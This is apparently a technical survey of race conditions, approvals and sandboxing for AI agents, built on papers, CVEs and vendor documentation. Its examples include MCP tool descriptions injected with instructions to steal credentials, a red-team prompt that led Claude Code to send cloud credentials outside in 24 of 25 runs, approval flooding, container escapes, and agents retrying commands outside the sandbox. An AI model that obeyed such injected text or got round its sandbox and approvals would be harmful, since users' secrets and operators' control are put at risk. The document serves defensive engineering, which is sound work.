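Lilienthal and Hong were the first to study this race in AI agents, and Rashidi's survey lists only one later paper on it. They started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, which simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office suite, and removed the injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls. They examined the reference sequence of calls for each of the remaining 66 tasks and labeled 56 as vulnerable, meaning that a later call assumes that what an earlier call read is still true. This count doesn't show how often the pattern causes harm.

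They tested three defenses, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the agent.

Prompt rewriting rewords the user's request to discourage plans in which the agent checks something first and acts on it later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 and made no safe plan vulnerable. A small effect was to be expected, because rewording a request can't combine separate read and write tools into one step.

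The second defense is a monitor that detects risky pairs of calls. Before any run, GPT-4o was used to classify every ordered pair of tools, based on their descriptions, by whether the first could check data that the second then uses. During a run, the monitor halts a call that completes such a pair. It caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of those that the agent itself generated. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, it scored 0.62 and 0.57 respectively. Lilienthal and Hong attribute these low scores to the monitor relying on tool descriptions alone, without the user's request or the agent's plan.

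The third defense replaces a flagged pair with a fused tool that performs both operations in one call. In the Slack environment, the only one timed for this test, fusing the tools cut the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defenses in place, the share of executed trajectories containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The paper doesn't define what the 12% measures. Hand labeling found 55 of 66 plans vulnerable, or 83%, so the 12% must be a different measure. It may be the share of runs the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight, and eight of 66 is 12%. If so, the improvement is that a weak detector flagged about three fewer runs.

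The paper's sample logs show a more basic problem with the fused tools. In one task, the agent has to find the channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply there. The agent reads the messages, picks a channel and composes the reply. The monitor then replaces the sending call with a tool that lists the channels and sends the message, but the choice of channel and the text still come from the earlier read. The 0.07 seconds is only the time between the fused tool's own two steps. Listing the channels again helps only if the tool compares the result with what the model relied on, and the logs show no such comparison.

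### Checking the page just before the click

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in agents that use a web browser. Its benchmark, DynWeb, has nine pages built to change while the agent is planning, and the paper adds five cases on real websites such as eBay and Google Sheets. In some cases an element moves, or an advertisement covers the link the agent meant to click. In others a value changes, such as the price of a plane ticket rising from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600. The rest involve a time limit, such as the expiry of a one-time password.

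Of the ten open-source agents tested, seven failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed the five cases with moving elements but failed the other nine. They handle moving elements because they identify a button by its place in the page's structure instead of its position on the screen, but this doesn't help when the price beside the button has changed. Some of the cases are judged harshly, however. In two of the real-site cases, an agent fails if it reports a stock or Bitcoin price that has changed by the time it answers, and a person reading the price aloud could fail the same way.

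Jiang and colleagues' defense records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model plans, then checks that record just before the action. If something relevant has changed, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. Otherwise, the action goes ahead. They tested the defense on one agent, OpenAI's sample application for computer use, and ran each case ten times. Without the defense, the fault appeared in every case, even when the prompt told the model to watch for page updates. With the defense, it never appeared. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action.

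The drawback is that many websites change constantly for harmless reasons, and each change can stop the agent. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but their evaluation measured delay and prevention, not the rate of needless interruptions, which an operator would need to know before using the defense on busy sites.

Xu built a similar check for desktop agents. It compares the screen and the list of open windows with their state at the time of the screenshot. The check stopped all 180 attempts to change what was visible under the pointer or elsewhere on the screen, and raised no false alarms in 30 harmless runs. But when a change to a web page altered what a button did without changing any pixels, the check stopped only one of 45 attempts, by chance. A check before an action covers only the properties it compares, so it should include whatever determines the action's effect, such as the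 address a form will be sent to.

### What a shorter gap is worth

Suppose that changes to a record arrive at random, once a minute on average and independently of what the agent does. The chance that at least one falls in a gap of *g* seconds is

```
1 - e^(-g/60)
```

The chance of a change is about 2.8% in the 1.70 seconds between separate calls and about 0.12% in the 0.07 seconds a fused tool takes. An agent that performs a thousand such operations a day would run into a change about 28 times with separate calls and about once with fused ones. If accidents are the only concern, shortening the gap is well worth it.

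An attacker who controls a web page or a shared document can often see when the agent reads it, and can time a change to come just afterward. Whether this succeeds depends on how quickly the attacker can react rather than on the average rate of changes, and 0.07 seconds is a long time for a program.

An attacker who doesn't know when the gap will occur can keep trying. If the attacker can get the agent to repeat the task 1,000 times, and changes arrive at random an average of once a minute, there is about a 69% chance that at least one will fall within the 0.07-second gap.

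In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of randomly timed changes with those of deliberately timed ones. They implemented 16 administrative operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role, on the database PostgreSQL. One version of the tool rereads the record just before acting, checks it and then writes. When other programs made changes at random times, this version made an unsafe write in at most 0.2% of attempts. In one busy setting, a version that skipped the second read did so in 66.0%. When the researchers placed each change exactly between the check and the write, the version that rereads the record made an unsafe write in 45.5% of trials. Only five of the 11 test conditions involved a harmful change, so the check failed in every trial with a harmful change.

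Jiang and colleagues tested the gap remaining in their defense by timing page changes to hit it. They succeeded 2 times in 1,000 with a fixed delay and 3 times in 1,000 with a random one. In their simplified model, planning is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 15 seconds, so an attacker's best possible success rate is 0.13 divided by 5, or 2.6%. They consider the remaining risk low because an attacker can't observe when planning ends. Many failed attempts would also alert the user. Still, Dean and Hu relied on a similar assumption about file races until Borisov and colleagues found ways to tell from outside when a program had made each call.

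### Making the check part of the write

To close the gap completely, the service that stores the record must check and change it in one indivisible operation. It then doesn't matter how long the model takes between calls.

The simplest method is a version number, which the service increases with every change and returns with every read. A write includes the number from the earlier read, and the service refuses the write if the current number is different. HTTP, the protocol of the web, supports this through a header called `If-Match`. The specification edited by Fielding says such conditions can be used to prevent a "lost update", which is what happened to the operator's upload limit. Repeating a refused request will fail every time. The client has to read the record again, apply its change to the current state and submit it with the new version tag, as http.dev's *if match* explains.

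The harness should store the version number and attach it to the write. Zheng and colleagues also let models copy the number into their own tool calls, and across three small open models this allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had read. Sometimes another change had meanwhile brought the record to that same number, so the version check passed by coincidence. When the harness supplied the number it had stored from the read, there were no unsafe writes.

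Checking a version number detects every change to a record, including harmless ones, so an added audit note will block a promotion just as a failed validation will. The operation can instead include the actual requirement, for example "subtract $600 only if the balance is at least $600". The acting tool can also read, check and write inside a transaction, a group of database operations that takes effect completely or not at all. A serializable transaction also guarantees that the result is the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. Zheng and colleagues compared these methods by inserting a change between the two calls.

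| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then a separate write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Version number held by the harness | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Requirement inside the write | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |

All four take less than a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the time the model needs. The transaction has to begin after the model has decided, or it would have the same problem as a long lock. A fused tool should work the same way, and it needs to contain both the second read and the rule that makes the action acceptable.

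A written requirement only helps if it is complete. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their written requirements did not mention, such as an expired approval or an exhausted quota, and the tool went ahead in every trial. The version number did better on three of the five, because those changes altered the record itself. If a tool's author can't list everything that matters, a version number is the safer choice, although it causes false alarms.

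Requirements that depend on another table need more care. One test operation deletes a file only if nothing refers to it, and the references are in a separate table. Zheng and colleagues added a check of that table to the statement that deletes the file. This worked for references that already existed, but when another program was adding a reference at the same moment, the tool deleted the file in all 100 trials. Making both programs lock the file's record first reduced the failures to zero and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

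The wording of a refusal also affects whether the agent retries. In cases where no retry could be safe, models retried 48.2% of the time when the message reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried 1.6% of the time when the message included the failed requirement and the current value. The tool refuses the retries in either case, but the more specific message reduces model runs and pointless calls.

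Even perfect conditions on each write don't protect a plan with several steps. Lyu and colleagues recorded an example on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. One agent had to find and repair every service that was running a faulty program image, and it listed three. A second agent then read the image of one of these services, which was still faulty, and used it to create a trial copy of the service. The first agent repaired the three services on its list, and both agents reported success. The trial copy still had the faulty image and was ready to receive real traffic at the next release. A condition on the second agent's write would have passed because the image was still current at that point, but the new copy had made the first agent's list outdated.

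Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent system handles such cases by notifying an agent when something it read has changed and letting the model decide whether its plan needs repair. Its correctness stayed within 5% of that achieved by running agents one at a time, and it ran 1.4 times as fast. But the guarantee depends on the model judging each notice correctly, and a budget model misjudged relevance in 5% of trials. That may be acceptable among cooperating agents, but it is weak protection against someone trying to deceive the model.

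An agent that only reads can still pass on an outdated conclusion. In a test reported in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, a ticket-sorting agent sometimes read the first version of a ticket and passed on its conclusion before a second version arrived. A system that validates only writes had nothing to check, because the agent wrote nothing. The handoff should include the ticket version the conclusion is based on, so that whoever acts on it can make the write conditional on that version still being current.

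### Retries and idempotency keys

A conditional write protects against changes made by others, but the agent can also repeat its own action, which an idempotency key guards against. If the agent sends a payment and the connection fails before the reply arrives, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. Without the key, sending it again could pay the supplier twice.

An idempotency key is a unique value that the client attaches to a request. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without acting again. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a standard header for the key, but it is an Internet draft, so the details still vary between services.

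Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper that uses keys and checks whether an action already took effect before repeating it. Their agent, which used a Gemini Flash-Lite model, activated customers and recorded invoices in a simulator that injected timeouts, delayed updates and partial failures. At the highest fault level, an agent that simply retried produced duplicates in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. With the wrapper, duplicates occurred in 20% of runs on both tasks. Each percentage is based on 25 runs.

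Most of the improvement seems to have come from the check. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked and never retried produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, while the full method produced them in about 28%. With so few runs, the difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to prefer automatic retries for an action that must not happen twice.

If an idempotency key is a hash of the agent's name, the action, its contents and a block of time, a retry that falls into the next block gets a new key and can cause a duplicate, while two intentional, identical payments within one block would count as one. It is safer for the harness to create a random key for each tool call, store it before sending the call, and reuse it for every retry. The harness should also find out whether an uncertain call succeeded before it returns control to the model, because a model that sees only a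 timeout may issue a new call, which would get a new key and could repeat the action.

A key does nothing about outdated information. A request based on yesterday's balance, sent once with a valid key, will go through.

### Two agents and one balance

Suppose two agents pay invoices from a company account that holds $1,000. Agent A has an invoice for $700, and agent B has one for $600.

| Moment | Agent A | Agent B | Balance |
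|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the balance | | $1,000 |
| 2 | | Reads the balance | $1,000 |
| 3 | Decides it can pay $700 | Decides it can pay $600 | $1,000 |
| 4 | Pays | | $300 |
| 5 | | Pays | −$300 |

Both agents reasoned correctly from what they had read. The result is worse if the tool stores a balance that the agent calculated. B would then write $400, and the account would appear to have money left after $1,300 had gone out.

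The tool below combines the repairs. The model supplies only the invoice number.

```
# The harness supplies version_read and key.

pay_invoice(invoice_id, version_read, key):
    begin transaction
        account = lock_and_read(company_account)
        earlier = find_request(key)
        if earlier exists:
            if earlier.invoice_id != invoice_id: refuse
            return earlier.result
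        invoice = lock_and_read(invoice_id)
        if invoice.version != version_read or invoice.status != "unpaid":
            result = "refused: the invoice has changed"
        else if account.balance < invoice.amount:
            result = "refused: the balance is too low"
        else:
            subtract invoice.amount from account.balance
            set invoice.status to "paid"
            add_transfer(invoice.payee, invoice.amount, key)
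            result = "paid"
        save_request(key, invoice_id, result)
    commit
    return result
```

If A's request arrives first, the balance drops to $300. B's request waits a few milliseconds for the lock, then fails because the balance is too low, and B's model gets a refusal it can act on. If the reply to A gets lost, the harness resends the request with the same key and receives "paid" without a second payment.

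The tool checks the invoice by its version number, but it checks the balance only to see that enough money remains. Any change to an invoice, such as a new amount or payee, is a good reason for the model to look at it again. Other payments change the balance all day, and they matter only if they leave too little money. If the tool had used a version number for the account too, a $5 payment by A would have forced B to start over.

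Checking the invoice's status prevents a double payment that the balance check would miss. If both agents tried to pay the same $400 invoice, the account would have enough money for both payments, and the two requests would have different keys. The second request would still fail because the invoice would no longer be unpaid.

The transaction covers the company's own database but not the bank, so the tool only records a transfer. A separate program then sends it to the bank with the same key. If the bank accepts such keys, the program can safely resend the transfer after a failure.

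### When the service offers no conditional write

Many services offer neither conditions nor keys, and websites operated through a browser almost never offer either. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers let an agent submit an action with a precondition, or briefly freeze part of a page. Browsers have no general mechanism for this today.

The operator can send every change through one wrapper that handles requests for the same record one at a time and rereads the record before each write. This is as good as a conditional write if nobody can change the record any other way. An employee who edits the record on the service's own web page bypasses the wrapper, and so does an agent with a copy of the access token.

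The operator could also remove the shared condition by giving A an allowance of $600 and B one of $400, and having the wrapper enforce them. A and B could then never overspend together, whatever the timing. But the wrapper would refuse both invoices in the example, even though the account could pay either one.

Some requests can include a limit. An order with a maximum price is safe if the price rises, provided the seller enforces the maximum. Similarly, an instruction to add $50 preserves a change that someone else has just made, while an instruction to set the total to $150 overwrites it.

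If none of these is possible, the wrapper can read the record again immediately before writing. That prevents most accidents. But an attacker who can change the record in the few milliseconds between that read and the write can still make the agent act on false information, and a legitimate change made in that interval can be lost.

A similar risk remains with retries. Without a key, a wrapper can look for the payment before sending it again, but Mansoor and colleagues note that duplicates are still possible. The service may not show the first payment yet, or the original request may still be on its way. For an irreversible payment, the wrapper should therefore report the result as unknown and leave the retry to a person who can call the bank.

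## How long should an approval remain valid?

Leaving an uncertain payment to a person helps prevent a duplicate, but it adds a delay of its own. An approval is a check, and the harness may rely on it seconds, hours or weeks after the person gives it. Suppose the web server's operator lets the agent run a project's test script and then restart the site. Several things can change before it does:

- The agent, or anyone who can edit the harness's saved state, may put different arguments into the command.
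- The command may stay the same while an update replaces the script it runs.
- A tool server may change its description of a tool or the arguments the tool takes.
- A new setting may send the tool's data to a different address.
- The operator may have withdrawn the change that made the restart necessary.

An approval should end at the first relevant change that software can detect. A time limit is useful for changes that software can't detect, but it isn't enough on its own because a file can change within a second.

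### Acting before the answer

Some software has acted before the user answered a request for approval. When Claude Code starts in a new directory, it asks whether the user trusts the files there. A project can include its own settings and plugins, some of which run code, so none of them should take effect until the user says yes.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) traces the flaw that let project code run too early to a bug in this startup dialog. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes a similar flaw that let plugins for Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, run a project's code before the user accepted the dialog. Version 1.0.39 fixed this second flaw.

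Claude Code can also do harm by reading a project's settings before the user has agreed to trust the project. According to *CVE-2026-21852* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, a malicious repository could obtain API keys from Claude Code versions before 2.0.65. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) attributes this to the project's settings, which could name the address for Claude Code's API requests. The program sent requests there before it showed the trust prompt. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) describes a later flaw, CVE-2026-33068, in which Claude Code took its permission mode from a project's settings before deciding whether to show the trust prompt, so a project could influence whether the user was asked to trust it.

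Rashidi classes the first of these flaws, CVE-2025-59536, as a check-to-use race. It was easier to exploit than most races because the attacker did not have to time a change. To fix it, the harness should load only the user's own settings at startup, ask for approval, and open the project's settings only after the user approves. Until then, it should not start other programs in the directory either, because a package manager may load a project's plugins automatically.

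The approval prompt also has to describe what the answer permits. Claude Code used to display the question "Do you trust the files in this folder?" GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) explains that this wording did not make clear that answering yes let the program execute those files without further confirmation. Anthropic corrected the wording. If a harness stores the answer for a whole directory, the approval also covers any files the next update adds, even though the user has never seen them.

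### Reviewed once, trusted afterwards

An MCP server sends the client a definition of each tool, with its name, description and arguments. The user may look at these definitions when adding the server, but the server can change them the next day. The description matters as much as the arguments because it can carry a prompt injection.

In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tested how seven MCP clients handled four malicious tool definitions (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, 2026). One tool was presented as adding two numbers, but its description included instructions for the model to read files containing credentials and pass their contents in an extra argument. In Cursor, the model did so, and the user saw only a request to add numbers. The other three tools were designed to log the user's activity, create a deceptive link,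 and download and run a script.

Of the 28 combinations of client and attack, 16 were safe. The attack partly succeeded in seven and fully succeeded in five, four of them in Cursor. Five clients accepted the definitions without any automatic check, and the other two had partial checks. Often the only protection was the model's refusal to follow the instructions. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument before the user approved a call, but the user had to scroll sideways to read a long value.

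Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the model. Their setup doesn't fully support this, because Cursor ran with its default selection of several models while most of the other clients used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The definitions were also malicious from the start, so the tests show how weak the first review can be, but not whether a client detects a later change.

Huang and colleagues recommend that publishers sign their tool definitions and that changed definitions be registered again. A signature shows who published a definition, but a dishonest publisher can also sign a harmful new version. The client should therefore also store a digest of the definition the user approved and compare it with a digest of the current definition whenever the server sends its tool list. If the two differ, the client should disable the tool until the user has reviewed the change.

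The settings that start a local MCP server need the same protection because, as NVIDIA notes, they contain a shell command. If a harness records the approval under the server's name alone, anyone who can edit a shared project's settings can replace the command, and the old approval will still apply.

Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, had a related flaw. It keeps the agents' API keys outside the virtual machines, where a proxy adds them to requests. The user approves which addresses may receive each key. PCQuest reports that the software did not properly enforce these approvals, so a change to a third-party agent kit could send a key to an unapproved address without prompting the user again. An attacker did not need to escape from the virtual machine, because the proxy outside it released the key. The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected 13 service integrations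 in versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0. The patch of November 30, 2026, makes the software enforce the approved addresses.

### Tying the approval to the action

European payment rules contain a good model for approvals. The code that confirms a remote payment must depend on the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. It argues that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval and it covers exactly the action that runs.

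Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software packages for building and running agents, and could measure the second condition for eight approval mechanisms. Three kept the action fixed after approval, one did so partly, and four did not. LangGraph and Agno, for example, run the action with whatever arguments are in the saved conversation when it resumes, so anyone with access to that conversation can change the action after a person has approved it. Other researchers had reported this problem in Agno up to version 3.0.9, and Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.1.3. Developers can add their own protections around these mechanisms, but only if they know the protections are needed.

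A wrapper for local commands could tie approvals to actions like this:

```
request_approval(program, arguments, directory, tool):
    action = copy_of(program, arguments, directory, tool)
    id = random_id()
    save(id, action, digest = fingerprint(action), task = current_task,
         expires = now + 10 minutes, status = "waiting")
    show_to_person(id, action)       # fixed code writes this text

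execute(id):
    lock(id)
    approval = load(id)
    if approval.status != "approved" or now > approval.expires
       or approval.task is closed:
        refuse
    if fingerprint(approval.action) != approval.digest:
        refuse
    set approval.status to "used", save it and unlock
    run(approval.action)

fingerprint(action):
    return sha256(canonical_json(
        real_path(action.program), sha256(contents of the program file),
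        action.arguments, real_path(action.directory),
        current_definition(action.tool)))
```

The wrapper computes the digest before the person sees the request, so a change made while they are reading also stops the command. The wrapper runs its stored copy of the action, and the agent supplies only the identifier. It marks the approval as used before running the command, so that a crash at that point wastes the approval instead of allowing a second run.

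Canonical JSON is a fixed way of writing data, so the same action always produces the same bytes. It also keeps values separate. If the code joined them together, the arguments `ab` and `c` would produce the same digest as `a` and `bc`. Every implementation has to use the same format. Kodathala and colleagues found that a Microsoft toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's own style. A checker in another language would compute different digests for three of five sample numbers, though this mismatch only causes unnecessary refusals.

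The agent must not be able to write to the approval records or to the program file. Otherwise it could mark its own request as approved, or replace the program between the last check and the run.

**The person also has to see the action itself.** In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a user asked for a report to go to their boss, and a compromised agent added a blind copy to another address. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the request when they read the agent's own description, which left out the copy, but refused it when trusted code displayed the actual arguments. Across a wider set of attacks, the models caught 98% with this display, up from 30% without it. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. No people took part, so the results don't show how carefully a tired operator would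 read the same display.

The trusted display in these tests comes from Kodathala and colleagues' own approval system, ASU, which escapes invisible characters and labels the agent's explanation as untrusted. ASU also has the user sign each approval on a phone. In the tests, the phone added no measurable protection over a trusted dialog on the agent's machine, though it should help if an attacker takes over that whole machine.

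### Changes the digest does not cover

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, gives `python3 setup.py` as an example of an uninformative request. The command looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The wrapper above hashes the Python interpreter and the script's name, so someone could rewrite the script after the approval without changing the digest.

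Adding the script's contents to the digest fixes this case, but the script may load other files, and those may load more. If the wrapper can't list them all in advance, it can copy the project to a location the agent can't write to, compute a digest of the whole copy and run the command there. Even then, the script may download code while it runs, which only a limit on network access can prevent.

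A remote tool has the same weakness. Its operator can change the program behind it without changing its definition, and the client cannot compute a digest of code on someone else's server. Approving a remote call therefore always requires some trust in the operator.

The digest also doesn't cover the facts behind the operator's decision. An operator who sees a balance of $1,000 and approves a $700 payment is relying on that balance. A tool like `pay_invoice` already checks the balance when it pays, but the approval should also include the version of the invoice that the operator saw.

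### Expiry, single use and revocation

A digest cannot show that the operator still wants a restart. The wrapper's ten-minute limit is arbitrary, and a sensible limit depends on how quickly the reasons for an action go out of date. Unanswered requests should expire too, or someone may approve yesterday's restart request in the morning.

The wrapper should record each used single-use approval outside the run's saved state, so that the agent's software cannot rewind the record. In five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues audited, restoring an earlier state of the run made a used approval valid again, and the action ran a second time.

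Some permissions have to cover several calls, such as reading and editing one file until a test passes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a reference monitor that withdraws such a permission when its subtask ends. One example is a task that adds a timeout setting to one file and has to carry it into a second.

1. A contract written before the task makes the first file, its test and the test command available. It lists the second file as available on request and forbids certain others.
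2. The model requests the second file. PORTICO finds it in the contract and issues handles, each valid for one resource and one kind of access during this grant.
3. The model reads and edits the file through the handles.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO removes the handles from the tools it offers the model, and refuses any later call that uses them.

Only trusted events can end or renew a grant, such as a person's decision or the result of a test that the monitor started, so the model cannot keep a grant by reporting that the work is unfinished.

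In ten runs, the model tried to reread a file after its grant had ended. PORTICO refused every time, while a version that issued the same grants but never revoked them allowed all ten attempts. In six attempts to write using replayed permissions, PORTICO blocked every write and the version without revocation allowed them all. These tests confirm that the mechanism works, but the version without revocation was almost certain to allow every attempt.

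PORTICO's effect on task completion is more informative. On one set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed allowlist. That difference includes the effect of starting with fewer permissions. A closer test of revocation used 42 combinations of model and real software project. Agents completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 with a version that lacked revocation. Some contracts ended a grant too early or offered no way to renew it, and some models did not ask again. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write, which could determine whether anyone uses such a system.

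If a subtask ends while a call is under way, its handle may be revoked after the check but before the action, which creates another check-to-use race. PORTICO's test version avoids this by handling one request at a time. A parallel version would have to check the handle again just before the action. Anything the model has already read stays in its context even after revocation.

PORTICO can refuse a handle immediately because every call passes through it, but a remote service that verifies a token without contacting the issuer will accept it until it expires. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) therefore suggests lifetimes of about five minutes, after which the agent must obtain a new token.

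### Asking every time

NVIDIA says a person should approve every instance of an action that would break the agent's isolation, such as a new network connection. It considers it inadequate to approve an action once and then let the agent repeat it. One reason to make approvals single-use is that the tenth connection may carry different data from the first. But NVIDIA also warns that people who get repeated requests may start approving them without reading them.

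Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, find that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while the agent works. They say that one request to reorganize code can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code. As evidence that people stop reading prompts, they cite browser security warnings, which they say users click through more than 90% of the time. That figure is weak evidence about agents, because browser warnings appear at a different rate and ask different things.

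More direct evidence comes from *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31, a prompt didn't show what the command would do. Some reports involved both problems. Misuse reports leave out the times a prompt prevented harm, so they can't show how well prompts work overall. Chen and Lin's 93% approval rate is also weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. Approval fatigue is very likely real, but these studies don't show how many harmful actions it lets through.

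A compromised agent can also deliberately fatigue the person who approves its requests. Kodathala and colleagues could test seven approval mechanisms for this, and none limited the number of requests. In five packages, a single model turn raised 20 requests at once. Their own system caps requests, merges duplicates and locks out an agent after repeated refusals. Flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated person, although that rate depends on how the simulation models attention.

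NVIDIA's rule is narrow. It lets the agent read and write files in its workspace without asking, except for configuration files, which are off limits. The agent then asks for approval only in exceptional cases, which are rare if the sandbox already permits most of the work. The rule would work poorly in a harness that asks about every file edit.

An "always allow" button reduces the prompts, but Wang and colleagues point out that such choices widen an agent's permissions over time and nothing narrows them again. ASU offers a better compromise. Its grants fix every argument except those the person explicitly allows to vary within a limit, and each grant has a maximum number of uses and an expiry time. The web server's operator could let the agent set the upload limit anywhere from 20 to 50 megabytes, up to three times that afternoon, and still approve each restart separately.

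## What does a sandbox still protect when a check fails?

Permission rules, path checks and approvals all determine whether a particular request should go ahead, and any of them can be wrong. A sandbox instead limits which files, network addresses and kernel functions a process can reach, regardless of what the process tries or who made the request.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine instructions but also asked the model to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defenses against injected instructions had nothing to detect, because the request came from the user. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach, or blocked the address, would have stopped the transfer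 in every run.

A sandbox permits every action inside its limits, including harmful ones. If an agent may write to a project, the sandbox allows it to add a back door as well as fix a bug, so the operator still needs checks on those writes.

### Ways to confine a process

Operating systems offer several mechanisms, and products often combine them.

| Mechanism | What it blocks | What it shares with the host | Main cost |
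|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock (Linux) | Files, and some network connections, outside a list the process accepts for itself | The kernel and everything on the list | Little delay, but a running process can only tighten its rules |
| seccomp (Linux) | System calls, by number and simple argument values | The kernel, through the remaining calls | Little delay, but it can't check a file path |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | Operations that a written profile does not permit | The kernel and whatever the profile permits | Little delay, but it works only on macOS |
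| Namespaces, set up by bubblewrap (Linux) | Files, processes and networks left out of the process's private view | The kernel and any directories placed in the view | Little delay, but the view is fixed at launch |
| gVisor | Direct use of most of the host's kernel, because a second kernel written as an ordinary program handles system calls | A small part of the kernel and any mounted files | Slower system calls and some incompatible programs |
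| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | Direct use of the host's kernel, because the guest has its own | The hypervisor, the hardware and any shared folders | Memory and startup time for a second system |

A seccomp filter can read a system call's number and arguments, but not the memory that those arguments point to. It therefore can't check a path, but it also avoids Watson's attack, in which another thread changes the path after the check. Bubblewrap can instead leave files out of the process's view of the filesystem, so that no path leads to them.

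Landlock, seccomp, Seatbelt and namespaces all leave the process using the host's kernel, where one serious bug can defeat the boundary. The software that sets up the boundary can also have bugs. Rashidi confirmed a flaw in runc, a program that starts containers, that leaked a file descriptor for a host directory into the container and allowed an escape. The container's private view of the filesystem did not prevent this, because a process can use an open descriptor without looking up a path. Rashidi also describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test in which capable models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had planted in containers. Operators should expect a capable agent to find a configuration mistake, although the test doesn't show that models can escape a container without such weaknesses.

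A virtual machine is the better choice for an agent that runs code from strangers, although it has practical drawbacks. Anthropic uses one for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, because it doesn't expect those users to judge shell commands. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program out and left only code execution inside. Corporate security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, but a network proxy it wrote itself failed.

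### What coding agents confine by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that sandboxed commands can then write only to the working directory, and that Claude Code prompts the user before a command contacts a new network domain. Commands can still read almost any file on the computer, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, unless the user blocks those paths.

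The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at certain events) run outside it. Anthropic warns that shell commands also run unsandboxed on native Windows. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore says that this sandbox is not enough on its own for fully unattended work. Users can instead run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

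Two default settings in Claude Code also let commands run without the sandbox. If a required package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and continues unsandboxed. If the sandbox makes a command fail, the model may retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission rules. An administrator can turn off both fallbacks and should do so wherever the sandbox is meant to be a firm limit. If they stay on, protection again depends on a person or a rule judging the command correctly.

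Codex is more confined by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that on a user's machine, the Codex sandbox turns off network access and limits writes to the workspace, which includes temporary directories such as `/tmp`. Inside the workspace, `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` stay read-only. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux.

These limits apply to commands that the model generates. For connected apps and MCP tools, Codex relies on approvals and always requests one before a call that the tool labels as destructive. That helps when the labels are accurate, but a malicious server can leave them off.

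*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that Cursor enables a Landlock-based sandbox by default and offers to rerun failed commands outside it. Cursor's own file tools could read and write outside the project without asking, except where a "best-effort blocklist" stopped them. The same comparison lists Landlock for Codex, but OpenAI's documentation no longer does, so Cursor's defaults may have changed too.

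A sandboxed process that can connect to a local service outside the sandbox, such as Docker's background program, may also be able to use that service's rights. Codex's optional network proxy blocks local addresses and local sockets unless the user lists them. On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional seccomp filter to block local sockets.

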